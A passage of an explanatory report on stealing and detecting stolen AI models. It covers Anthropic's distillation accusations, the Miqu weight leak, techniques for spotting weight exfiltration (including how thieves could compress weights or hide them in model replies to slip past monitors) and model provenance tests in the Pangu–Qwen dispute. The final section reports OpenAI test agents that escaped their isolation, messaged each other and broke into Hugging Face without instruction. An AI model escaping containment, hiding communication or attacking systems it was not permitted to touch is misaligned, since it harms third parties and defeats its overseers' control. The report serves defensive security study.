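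The ministry is right that the technique is neutral, but that does not address the means of access. Anthropic describes false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. Using a stolen card is fraud whatever the buyer does with the purchase. Breaking the terms of service is usually less serious, and a company would normally pursue it as a breach of contract. It is least clear whether someone who obtained the answers honestly may train on them. A provider might have a stronger trade secret claim over its encrypted reasoning than over the answers, since it tries to hide the reasoning but sells the answers to anyone with an approved account. When *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the accusations, Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three companies accused in February.

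Lichtenberg also described the mockery they received. In September 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Music publishers are suing it for over $3 billion in a case about more than 20,000 songs, and OpenAI faces copyright suits of its own. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from theirs but received no answer.

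Anthropic could answer with the argument it made to the US Copyright Office in 2023, that training on copyrighted works was fair use partly because it "does not prevent the sale of the original works". A model distilled from Claude, by contrast, competes directly for Claude's customers. Authors and songwriters can reply that AI-generated text and lyrics compete with their work too, and the courts have to decide that question among others.

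The comparison is closest on access. The authors objected that Anthropic took pirated copies of books it could have bought, and Anthropic objects that the laboratories used fake accounts to get answers it would not have sold them. Both complaints can be justified. Anthropic's record weakens its moral claim to call this theft, but it doesn't excuse stealing a customer's key.

The laboratories' own customers have grounds for complaint regardless of who owns Claude's answers, because people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek had their requests passed to an American company. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. The Chinese outlet Caixin put the alleged leak of Chinese users' data in the headline of its article,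 *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The commerce ministry's statement came a day before Anthropic's report and so doesn't address it.

### How much a copied model gains

Anthropic says its own experiments significantly improved models' programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even if the collected exchanges contain little about them, because better reasoning carries over to other subjects. If so, blocking only dangerous questions would not prevent a copy from becoming dangerous. But the September report gives no scores or sample sizes for these experiments, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

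Anthropic has used its claims of distillation to defend American limits on chip exports. Critics take the success of Chinese laboratories as a sign that these limits have failed. Anthropic replies that their advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips. Sokhansanj, in a legal commentary first published by Lawfare, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, is more worried, since a laboratory can use a copied model to help develop the next one.

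It is hard to tell from a finished model how much distillation contributed to its abilities. According to ANI, a US government centre rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities so far, and Anthropic says Zhipu distilled American models while developing it. But Zhipu also built its own training tasks from public collections of software flaws, which may account for part of the improvement.

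The evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude is just as ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers, but a model can also learn to do this from text on the web. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that the White House also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips. If that is true, extra computing power could explain some of K3's quality.

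A controlled comparison would be more informative. Researchers could give two copies of the same open-weight model equal amounts of further training, one on Claude's answers and the other on freely available material. By repeating this with different numbers of exchanges, they could estimate how much a laboratory gains from 1 million, 15 million or 150 million. Anthropic could authorise such a study or publish the details of its own. The results would also help show whether cutting extraction by 90 per cent is enough.

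## Detecting the theft of model weights: the Mistral leak of 2024

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, whereas the laboratories that distilled Claude had only its answers to learn from. Mistral, a French AI company, had weights leaked in January 2024, when a customer's employee put one of its unreleased models on the internet.

### How the copy surfaced

On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on the message board 4chan that day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* (2024). In most early tests the model matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had openly released, and on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional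 AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* (2024).

The main clue to the model's origin was an instruction on its download page to format prompts as for a Mistral model. Some also guessed that its name, "miqu", stood for "Mistral quantized". A quantized model stores each weight less precisely, so it takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware. Neither clue was proof, since anyone can choose a name or train a model to use Mistral's format. Others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model for publicity.

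By 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

In Mensch's account, Mistral had given the weights to the customer, so the leak required no break-in. The employee presumably had permission to use the weights. Mistral's access logs could not have recorded a copy made on the customer's computers, and neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder describes any warning before the model appeared in public.

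The watermark might have shown which customer's copy had leaked, but Mensch did not explain what it contained. Mistral could have demanded that Hugging Face remove the files, or taken action against the customer. Instead, Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". In the replies, under Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, one user pointed out that people had already converted the files back to the more precise 16-bit format several times. Conversion can't restore the lost precision, but each converted file was another copy that Mistral would have needed to have removed.

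Many of the replies praised Mistral for its good humour, although one angry commenter said the model was stolen and warned that it might have serious hidden flaws. The relaxed response was appropriate for an old model that the company was about to surpass, but it would be much less appropriate for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

No theft or leak of a major company's unreleased weights seems to have become public since. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, which does not list weights among the losses. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. A victim may not notice that its weights were copied, or may not disclose it, and a thief who wants to use a model privately has no reason to post it on 4chan.

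### Where weights can leave

Mistral's weights leaked through a customer, but developers also keep copies in several places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack model weights. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Picking AI's Brain* that these fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

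| Location | Who might copy the weights | Why the copying may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | An intruder or a researcher | Training software regularly saves and moves complete copies |
| Inference servers, which run the model for users | An intruder or an engineer | The servers send data to the outside world all day |
| Cloud partner | An intruder at the partner or one of its employees | The developer may not see the partner's logs |
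| Customer's servers | An intruder or a customer's employee, as with Miqu | The developer usually sees nothing |

Insiders are a risk in every row because they can use their normal credentials. An engineer may open the weights every week, while an intruder first has to find them and work out how to open them.

Nevo and colleagues define five security levels (SLs), based on which attackers a system can probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as follows:

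| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those organisations |

The Miqu leak probably took little technical skill, but this scale does not include insider threats until SL3. A company could therefore keep out most professional hackers and still lose its weights to an enthusiastic employee.

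Developers have since published some of their progress. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company introduced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. One control requires two people to authorise access to the weights. But the ASL3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders and those working under a state's influence, so it falls short of a strict reading of SL3. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes that the company meets even its own standard (the RSP is Anthropic's safety policy). Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because they can't inspect the controls.

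RAND extended its framework in July 2026 to cover the methods and know-how behind AI models. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some of this knowledge can leak from a company in a brief conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they come in one very large file.

### Noticing a copy in progress

Access logs can reveal an unusual read of the weights. An inference server typically reads the whole file when it starts and has little reason to read it again, so a second complete read in the middle of the night should trigger an alarm, particularly if it comes from someone's personal account. On a training cluster, legitimate programs read and write these files constantly, so responders need to compare each read with the schedule of planned jobs. Requiring two people to approve access also helps, because a read without a matching approval stands out.

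Decoy files produce fewer false alarms. A developer can fill a large file with random numbers, name it after an unreleased model and set an alert on it. No real job uses the file, so anyone who opens it is probably exploring without permission. The canary record in the dishwasher company's database worked the same way. A decoy will not catch someone who already knows where the real weights are, as most insiders do.

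A thief may also compress the weights before sending them, which takes computing power. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that defenders might detect this extra work, but warn that the load on inference servers varies a lot, which could hide it.

An intruder who controls a server may be able to switch off its alarms or falsify its logs. A limit on outbound data gives the developer another chance to catch the theft, provided that separate equipment enforces it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind. They slow all traffic leaving the systems that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

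### How much time an outbound limit buys

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits a second it would take about 22 hours, and at 10 gigabytes a day it would take 100 days.

Compression shortens these times. Brown and colleagues shrank models much further than companies normally do, then repaired some of the damage with additional training. Thieves can compress a model this far because, unlike companies, they don't need the compressed version to run efficiently and can spend time and money restoring it. Brown and colleagues conclude that compressing weights by a factor of 16 to 100 could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

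That range is measured from weights stored at two bytes each. The factor of 16 refers to a model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, only about seven times smaller than one byte per parameter. The table shows the trillion-parameter model at this and two other compression levels.

| Storage per parameter | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (one byte) | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 100 days |
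| 3 bits | 375 GB | 8 hours | 38 days |
| 1.15 bits | 144 GB | 3 hours | 14 days |
| 0.1 bits | 12.5 GB | 17 minutes | 30 hours |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed little when compressed to 0.1 bits per weight, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. At 1.15 bits, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. These results don't show how well a trillion-parameter model would work after such compression, so a developer would be unwise to count on the full 100 days.

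The lost time matters because defenders have another chance to notice the theft each day. If that chance is 5 per cent a day, they have a 99 per cent chance of noticing the theft over 100 days, but only about a 50 per cent chance over 14 days. This assumes that the daily chance stays the same, as Brown and colleagues do in their model. In practice, a thief who sends data faster is probably easier to spot.

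Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. The fastest finishes before anyone can react, for instance because thousands of servers each send a small part of the weights. A limit on each server does not prevent this. If 100 servers may each send 10 gigabytes a day, they can send a one-terabyte model in a day, so the developer must also limit the total. A theft that takes days or weeks gives responders time to step in. The slowest takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing.

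Developers can't set the data limit too low, because paying customers expect answers. Rinberg and colleagues note that a provider often sends and receives hundreds of gigabytes a day. A limit of 10 gigabytes could suit a research cluster that needs little outside contact, but it might shut down a popular chatbot.

### Checking the replies themselves

An intruder who controls an inference server could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary replies to customers. Because this traffic looks normal and stays within the limit, the developer has to check whether the model produced the replies.

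A model chooses each token partly at random, but the server generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Rinberg and colleagues propose a check in which a second, trusted server receives the same prompt, seed and reply and works out which token the model should have chosen at each point. Differences may be signs of tampering, but they can also occur because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which occasionally changes the result when two tokens are almost equally likely to be chosen.

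In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the original. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model this way would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Their summary gives a false positive rate of less than 1 per cent, or up to 10,000 false alarms per million harmless tokens, but the main text gives 0.01 per cent, or about 100.

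The trusted server can check a random sample of replies rather than all of them. If 1 per cent of replies contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. But the developer must keep complete, tamper-proof logs, protect the trusted server from the same intruder, and choose the sample unpredictably.

A follow-up experiment in October 2026 showed that the way a developer combines the results matters a great deal. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, looked for suspicious differences that accumulate over many replies. They designed their alarm to have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off falsely, however long it ran, provided that normal traffic stayed like the sample they had used to set it up. They tested it on four models, with simulated streams of 250 replies.

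The new alarm caught every stream from the less informed of two simulated attackers, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and never went off on harmless traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a version of the 2025 method that raised an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. It missed all of the same attacks and went off on nearly every harmless stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the ratings, so this result is stronger evidence against the first-token rule than against the approach as a whole.

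The new alarm did less well against an attacker who knew the seed and hid less data in each reply. On two models it caught every stream at the highest of three leak rates, but on the other two it caught almost none at any rate. The fastest stream it missed completely carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, moving 1 terabyte would take roughly 260 trillion tokens, or 260 days of output for a service that produces a trillion tokens a day. Compressing the weights to 144 gigabytes would cut this to about 38 days. These figures assume that the attacker controls every server, so a real theft would probably be slower. A password or an encryption key, however, is small enough to get out almost immediately.

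Checking replies would not have helped Mistral, because the employee could copy the file directly.

### After the weights are gone

Responders should first find out whether the thief has finished. An incomplete copy is probably worth far less than a complete one, so cutting the connection still helps even after most of the file has gone. If suspicious replies are the only evidence, Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting the output of the users or systems involved, isolating the machines, and comparing alarms from different systems to locate the break-in.

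The developer then has to cancel every password, token and key that the thief used or could have read. This protects the next model and the remaining copies of the current one, but not the stolen file. Even if that file was encrypted, a thief who has the old key can still decrypt it.

Takedown requests can help if the weights appear in public. Most people download models from a few large sites, and removing a file there makes it harder for casual users to find. But copies can multiply within days, as happened with the Miqu files. If the thief keeps the weights private, the developer has nobody to send a request to.

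A forensic watermark, a mark hidden in the weights, can help the developer trace a copy that surfaces. Brown and colleagues embedded a mark recording when and where a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. If each customer's copy carries a different mark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked, which may deter careless employees. Without a readable mark, investigators must compare the suspect model with the original in other ways.

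Some people need a warning whether or not the law requires one. Cloud partners and customers with their own copies may have the same weakness the thief exploited. If the developer trained the model on a customer's private data, the thief may be able to extract some of that data. Governments will want to know about the theft of a model that could help with serious attacks, especially if they suspect another state stole it.

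The developer must also reconsider any safety decision that relied on controlling access. For example, if it offered a model's advanced biology skills only to scientists whose identity it had checked, the thief and anyone the thief gives a copy to can now use those skills without any check.

The theft also makes the official service less safe, because a thief can try thousands of prompts on the stolen copy without alerting the provider, then use the ones that work on the provider's own version. The provider should therefore retest its classifiers, assuming that attackers can study the model for as long as they like, and it may have to replace the model sooner than planned.

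None of these steps fully undoes the theft, because the developer can't prove that every copy is gone. Even if police seize a computer or the thief promises to delete the file, another copy could be stored elsewhere. The commercial loss shrinks over time, as it did for Mistral, because better models make the stolen one less attractive. The danger may last longer. Software companies can fix the flaws that an old model can exploit, but instructions for making a dangerous biological virus will still work years later.

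## Recognising a stolen model in someone else's product: the Pangu and Qwen dispute

Mistral's chief executive confirmed within days that the Miqu files came from his company. When the accused company denies copying, investigators have to compare the models. In July 2025, a little-known group calling itself HonestAGI compared Huawei's open-weight model Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's.

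### What HonestAGI measured

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a model has many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) alleged in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, posted on GitHub on 4 July, that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights, then training it further. It costs much less than training a model from scratch.

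A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has four attention matrices, which are tables of weights that help the model relate each token to the others. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of every attention matrix, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. This gave them four curves per model, each running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves so that only the shape mattered, then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means the shapes are identical, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

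For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also looked at models with a known history. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had almost the same curves as the original, and a small Qwen model kept similar curves after its developers openly upcycled it.

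HonestAGI's second piece of evidence was the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as reported in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (Zhang, 2025). The article also reports that the paper's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using some code from other open-source models and said it had marked the copyright as the licences required (Zhang, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, 2025).

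### Why the evidence fell short

Commenters on Chinese developer forums objected that comparing standard deviations cannot establish whether two models are related. Among models with known histories, copies tend to have similar curves, but the accusation holds only if unrelated models rarely do. Twelve models are too few to establish that, and Yoon and colleagues gave no false positive rate. Each curve has only one point per layer, typically a few dozen. If the spread of the weights tends to rise smoothly from early to late layers in many models, their curves will correlate strongly even without copying.

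The score of 0.927 is also less exceptional than it looks, because some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. Pangu also divides text into tokens differently from Qwen. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had replaced the weights for the tokens that didn't match, but they offered no evidence.

The copyright line shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei admits. It doesn't show that Huawei copied the model's weights, because a company can run Alibaba's code with weights it has trained itself.

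Nobody has publicly established whether Huawei started from Qwen's weights. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July 2025. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. Almost a year later, 羊城晚报's *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026) still called the matter a controversy over originality and reported no finding. It also mentioned an online essay, attributed to a Huawei employee, about Pangu's development.

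A later report complicates Huawei's denial. According to 凤凰网's *华为多名AI人才离职创业！90后 "盘古少帅" 新公司估值达1亿美元* (2026), Wang Yunhe, who then headed the lab, told colleagues that Pangu was not developed entirely from scratch but that its open-source components came legally from public sources. This is a second-hand account of an internal message, and "components" could mean code rather than weights.

Qwen2.5-14B is an open-weight model, so even proof that Huawei copied it would not have made this a theft like the Miqu leak. Developers routinely build on such models under licences that set conditions, such as keeping a copyright notice. If Huawei did start from Qwen, it may have broken one of these conditions, or it may have complied with the licence but misled the public about its own work. Yoon and colleagues called the suspected reuse "unauthorized" without showing which condition Huawei had broken.

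### Comparing the weights

A better test depends on what the investigator can get hold of.

| Test | What the investigator needs | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The weights of both models | One model descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor |
| Asking planted questions | Access to the suspect model, and secret questions planted before the original was released | The suspect is a copy of the marked model |
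| Comparing behaviour | Access to the suspect, the supposed original and some unrelated models | The models are unusually alike, for whatever reason |

Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations whose order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 7 with unit 912, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. Units start with random weights, so there is no reason for unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in a model trained separately. But in a copy, unit 7 starts with the weights of the original's unit 7 and normally still resembles it.

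*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this idea. The test matches the units of one model with similar units in the other, then checks whether the matched units occupy the same positions. With ten units, an unrelated model would have all ten in the right positions by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. The test measures how well the two orders agree, so it doesn't require a perfect match. It combines the results from all layers into a p-value, which is the probability that two independently trained models would agree at least this well.

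Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them, with p-values too small for the computer to store. It also worked on Llemma, which was built by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also showed that Miqu was related to Llama 2, which supports Mistral's account of how it built the model.

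Such a test could conceivably give a false match for two models trained separately on the same text. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They compared the pair at four points during training with four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable, since about one in 20 should fall below 0.05 by chance. The comparison ended after 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a commercial model's training.

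Someone who disguises copied weights before releasing them can defeat the basic test. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version that compares how the units respond to text and works on models of different designs. It separated related from unrelated pairs just as clearly, and still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. However, its p-values are supported by results from 141 unrelated pairs rather than by a mathematical proof.

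This second version would suit Pangu and Qwen better than HonestAGI's curves, because both models are public but differ in design. It might still miss a connection after extensive training, so a negative result would not fully clear Huawei. According to Yoon and colleagues, Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as in Llemma's further training.

Newer methods address some of these gaps. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) tested a comparison of weight matrices on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, including models that developers had upcycled or trained for much longer. The method classified every pair correctly and took less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. But 90 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3 per cent.

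### Planting secret questions

Most commercial models are available only through an app or an API, so an investigator can ask them questions but can't inspect their weights. An owner can prepare for this by planting fingerprints, which means training the model before release to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. For example, it might always begin its reply to one particular question about growing tomatoes with the word "Curiously". If a competitor's product gives the same unusual answers to many of these questions, it probably contains a copy of the owner's model.

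Fingerprint questions made of gibberish are easy to plant without affecting the model's normal work, but anyone running a stolen copy can filter them out. Ordinary questions are harder to spot, but training a model to answer them with random words makes it worse at other tasks. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used ordinary questions and chose answers that the model considered plausible but would not usually give. They planted 24,576 such pairs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with little loss of quality. After they fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, more of these fingerprints survived than with two earlier designs.

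An owner needs many planted questions because each may work only once. The owner has to reveal the questions to prove a match, and other people running stolen copies can then block them. At 20 questions per test, 24,576 questions would last for about 1,200 tests. Planted questions can also mark each customer's copy separately, though customers who compare copies may be able to weaken the marks.

A company could also fake evidence of theft by asking a rival's model thousands of questions, picking out the oddest answers and claiming to have planted them. To guard against this, an owner could deposit its list of planted questions and answers with a trusted third party before releasing its model.

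### How often an innocent model would match

Suppose the owner asks a suspect model 20 secret questions and treats five or more matching answers as a positive result. An unrelated model has a 1 per cent chance of giving the planted answer to any one question. If the matches are independent, the probability of exactly *k* matches is

C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 20. For five matches this is 15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 1.33 in a million. Adding the probabilities of six or more matches brings the total to about 1.4 in a million.

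That seems negligible for a single suspect, but an owner might scan every model on a large website. The next table shows what would happen if the owner scanned 100,000 unrelated models.

| Matches required | Chance for one unrelated model | Expected false matches among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% | About 18,000 |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| At least 5 | 1.4 in a million | About 0.14 |

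Even if the owner requires five matches, the scan has about a 13 per cent chance of flagging at least one innocent developer's model. The owner can reduce this risk by putting another 20 questions to any model it flags, since an unrelated model would again pass only 1.4 times in a million.

A stricter threshold would miss more real copies, because further training can erase some of the planted answers. A copy that retains half of them will produce at least five matches more than 99 per cent of the time, but one that retains only a quarter will do so about 59 per cent of the time.

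The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent. In Nasery and colleagues' experiment, the original Llama model gave the planted answers an average probability of 1.4 per cent before the researchers trained it to prefer them. But they drew each answer at random from only three candidates, which guarantees only that any unrelated model's chance of a match is at most one in three. At that rate, an unrelated model would reach five matches about 85 per cent of the time. The owner should therefore measure the rate on a range of unrelated models before accusing anyone.

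The independence of the questions matters just as much. If all 20 were slight variations on the tomato question, a model that happened to give the planted answer to one might give it to all of them. In the worst case, the chance of a false match would be 1 per cent rather than 1.4 in a million, and a scan of 100,000 models would produce about 1,000 false matches.

A court could also misread the number as the chance that a matching model is unrelated, when it is the chance that an unrelated model would match. If one of 100,001 scanned models is a copy and the test is certain to catch it, about one in eight matches will be false on average.

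### Comparing how models behave

Owners who planted no hidden marker in their model can compare its ordinary answers with the suspect's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models short random prompts that had no obvious continuation and recorded the first token of each reply. They counted how often the suspect produced the same token as its supposed parent.

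No fixed level of agreement proves a connection, because all models of English agree to some extent. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measured how often the suspect agreed with unrelated control models as well. They declared a match only if the suspect agreed with its supposed parent more than with any control model, by more than chance would explain. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, since enough comparisons will eventually produce a match by chance.

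They tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the connections it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. The tested models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Pangu's 72 billion. Most models in the larger of the two collections were derived from another model, but an owner scanning the internet for copies of one particular model would find few, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, as with the detectors for malicious accounts.

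The standard correction limits errors due to chance, but not errors caused by a poor choice of control models. Two hospitals might independently train models on similar medical texts, and those models might complete medical sentences in the same way. If all the controls are general chatbots, the hospitals' models will look related. Controls trained on medical texts would show that the agreement is normal for the subject.

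Nikolić and colleagues also did not test cases where someone deliberately alters a model's answers to hide its origin. Heavy further training can make the similarity too weak to detect.

A model can have several parents, because developers can combine the weights of different models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding a set of likely ancestors instead of just one. The set should include all the true ancestors with a probability that the investigator chooses in advance, and it stayed small in the experiments. This would help a company that finds a flaw in one model work out which of its products inherited it.

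### Why distillation is harder to prove

A distilled model contains none of its teacher's weights. Its developer can start from new random weights and train them on the teacher's answers, so unit 7 in the student has no special connection with unit 7 in the teacher. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent, and their test should find no relation. If the developer starts from an open-weight model instead, the test will show that the student is related to that model and not to the teacher.

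Planted questions will usually fail too, because the student learns from the answers the distiller collected, and a distiller who doesn't know the secret questions is unlikely to ask them. A provider could instead put a watermark in all its answers. In one scheme that Yoon and colleagues describe, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the model uses words from one list slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on enough of these answers might do the same, and the provider could test for this by counting words from that list in the student's replies. But rewording the answers before training can remove the watermark, and someone could imitate it to incriminate an innocent company.

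That leaves comparisons of behaviour, which can show that a student model resembles its teacher but can't easily show why. Suppose a suspect model agrees with Claude on 60 per cent of prompts, while five older models agree with it on 45 to 50 per cent. The difference could come from distillation, but it could also come from Claude's answers that people have posted online, some of which any developer who trains on recent web pages will collect. If a new model whose developer never used Claude also agrees with it on 58 per cent of prompts, most of the apparent evidence of distillation disappears. Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude is ambiguous for the same reason.

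Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Many models will give the right date for a battle, but few will independently give the same wrong one. Both models may still have learned the mistake from the same web page. An investigator could also compare the suspected model with its developer's previous model. A sudden increase in similarity to Claude soon after Claude's release would strengthen the case, but would not rule out the web as the source.

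The error rates Nikolić and colleagues report don't apply to distillation, because they tested models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. Researchers could measure the rates for distillation on pairs of models where only one trains on the teacher's answers, as in the controlled comparison proposed for Claude. Until a test has passed such a trial, records of who collected the answers, such as Anthropic's traffic data, will usually be better evidence than the finished model.

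### What a positive result justifies

A match in a large scan is reason enough for an inquiry. The owner can repeat the test with new questions and ask the other developer how it built the model. Saved copies from the start of training are especially useful, because *SeedPrints* (Tong et al.) found that a model's random starting weights leave a mark that remains detectable through training and later adaptation. Huawei could therefore let an independent examiner check whether the finished Pangu descends from random starting weights in Huawei's own records, and would not have to publish its training data.

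A takedown request requires more, because removing a model from a public website also affects people who have built products on it. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a false positive can force developers to withdraw a model or retrain it from a clean one. Before asking for removal, the owner should have a second positive test and evidence that it owns the original, and be able to name the licence condition the other developer broke. If the problem is a missing copyright notice, asking the developer to add one is more proportionate than asking a website to delete the model.

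In court, the owner would also have to rule out innocent explanations for a genuine match. Miqu and another company's fine-tuned version of Llama 2 would test as related because both started from Meta's weights, even though neither developer copied the other. A weight comparison also doesn't establish which model came first, so the owner needs dated records. The company selling the product may have bought the model in good faith from a supplier. For an open-weight model such as Qwen, the owner would also have to show that the licence did not permit the use.

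## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two companies each held records of the intrusion, and they established who was responsible on the day they compared their records, a week after the attack had ended. In the case of Huawei and Alibaba's models, by contrast, investigators argued over resemblances between the models.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model. The agents' isolation from the internet and from one another failed. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so the US agencies would call the intrusion a control incident.

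### From the first warning to the reports

The dates below (in UTC) come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the technical report OpenAI published in August, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The last is the report of a joint investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

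| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders discover that agents have taken over an internal software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
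| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
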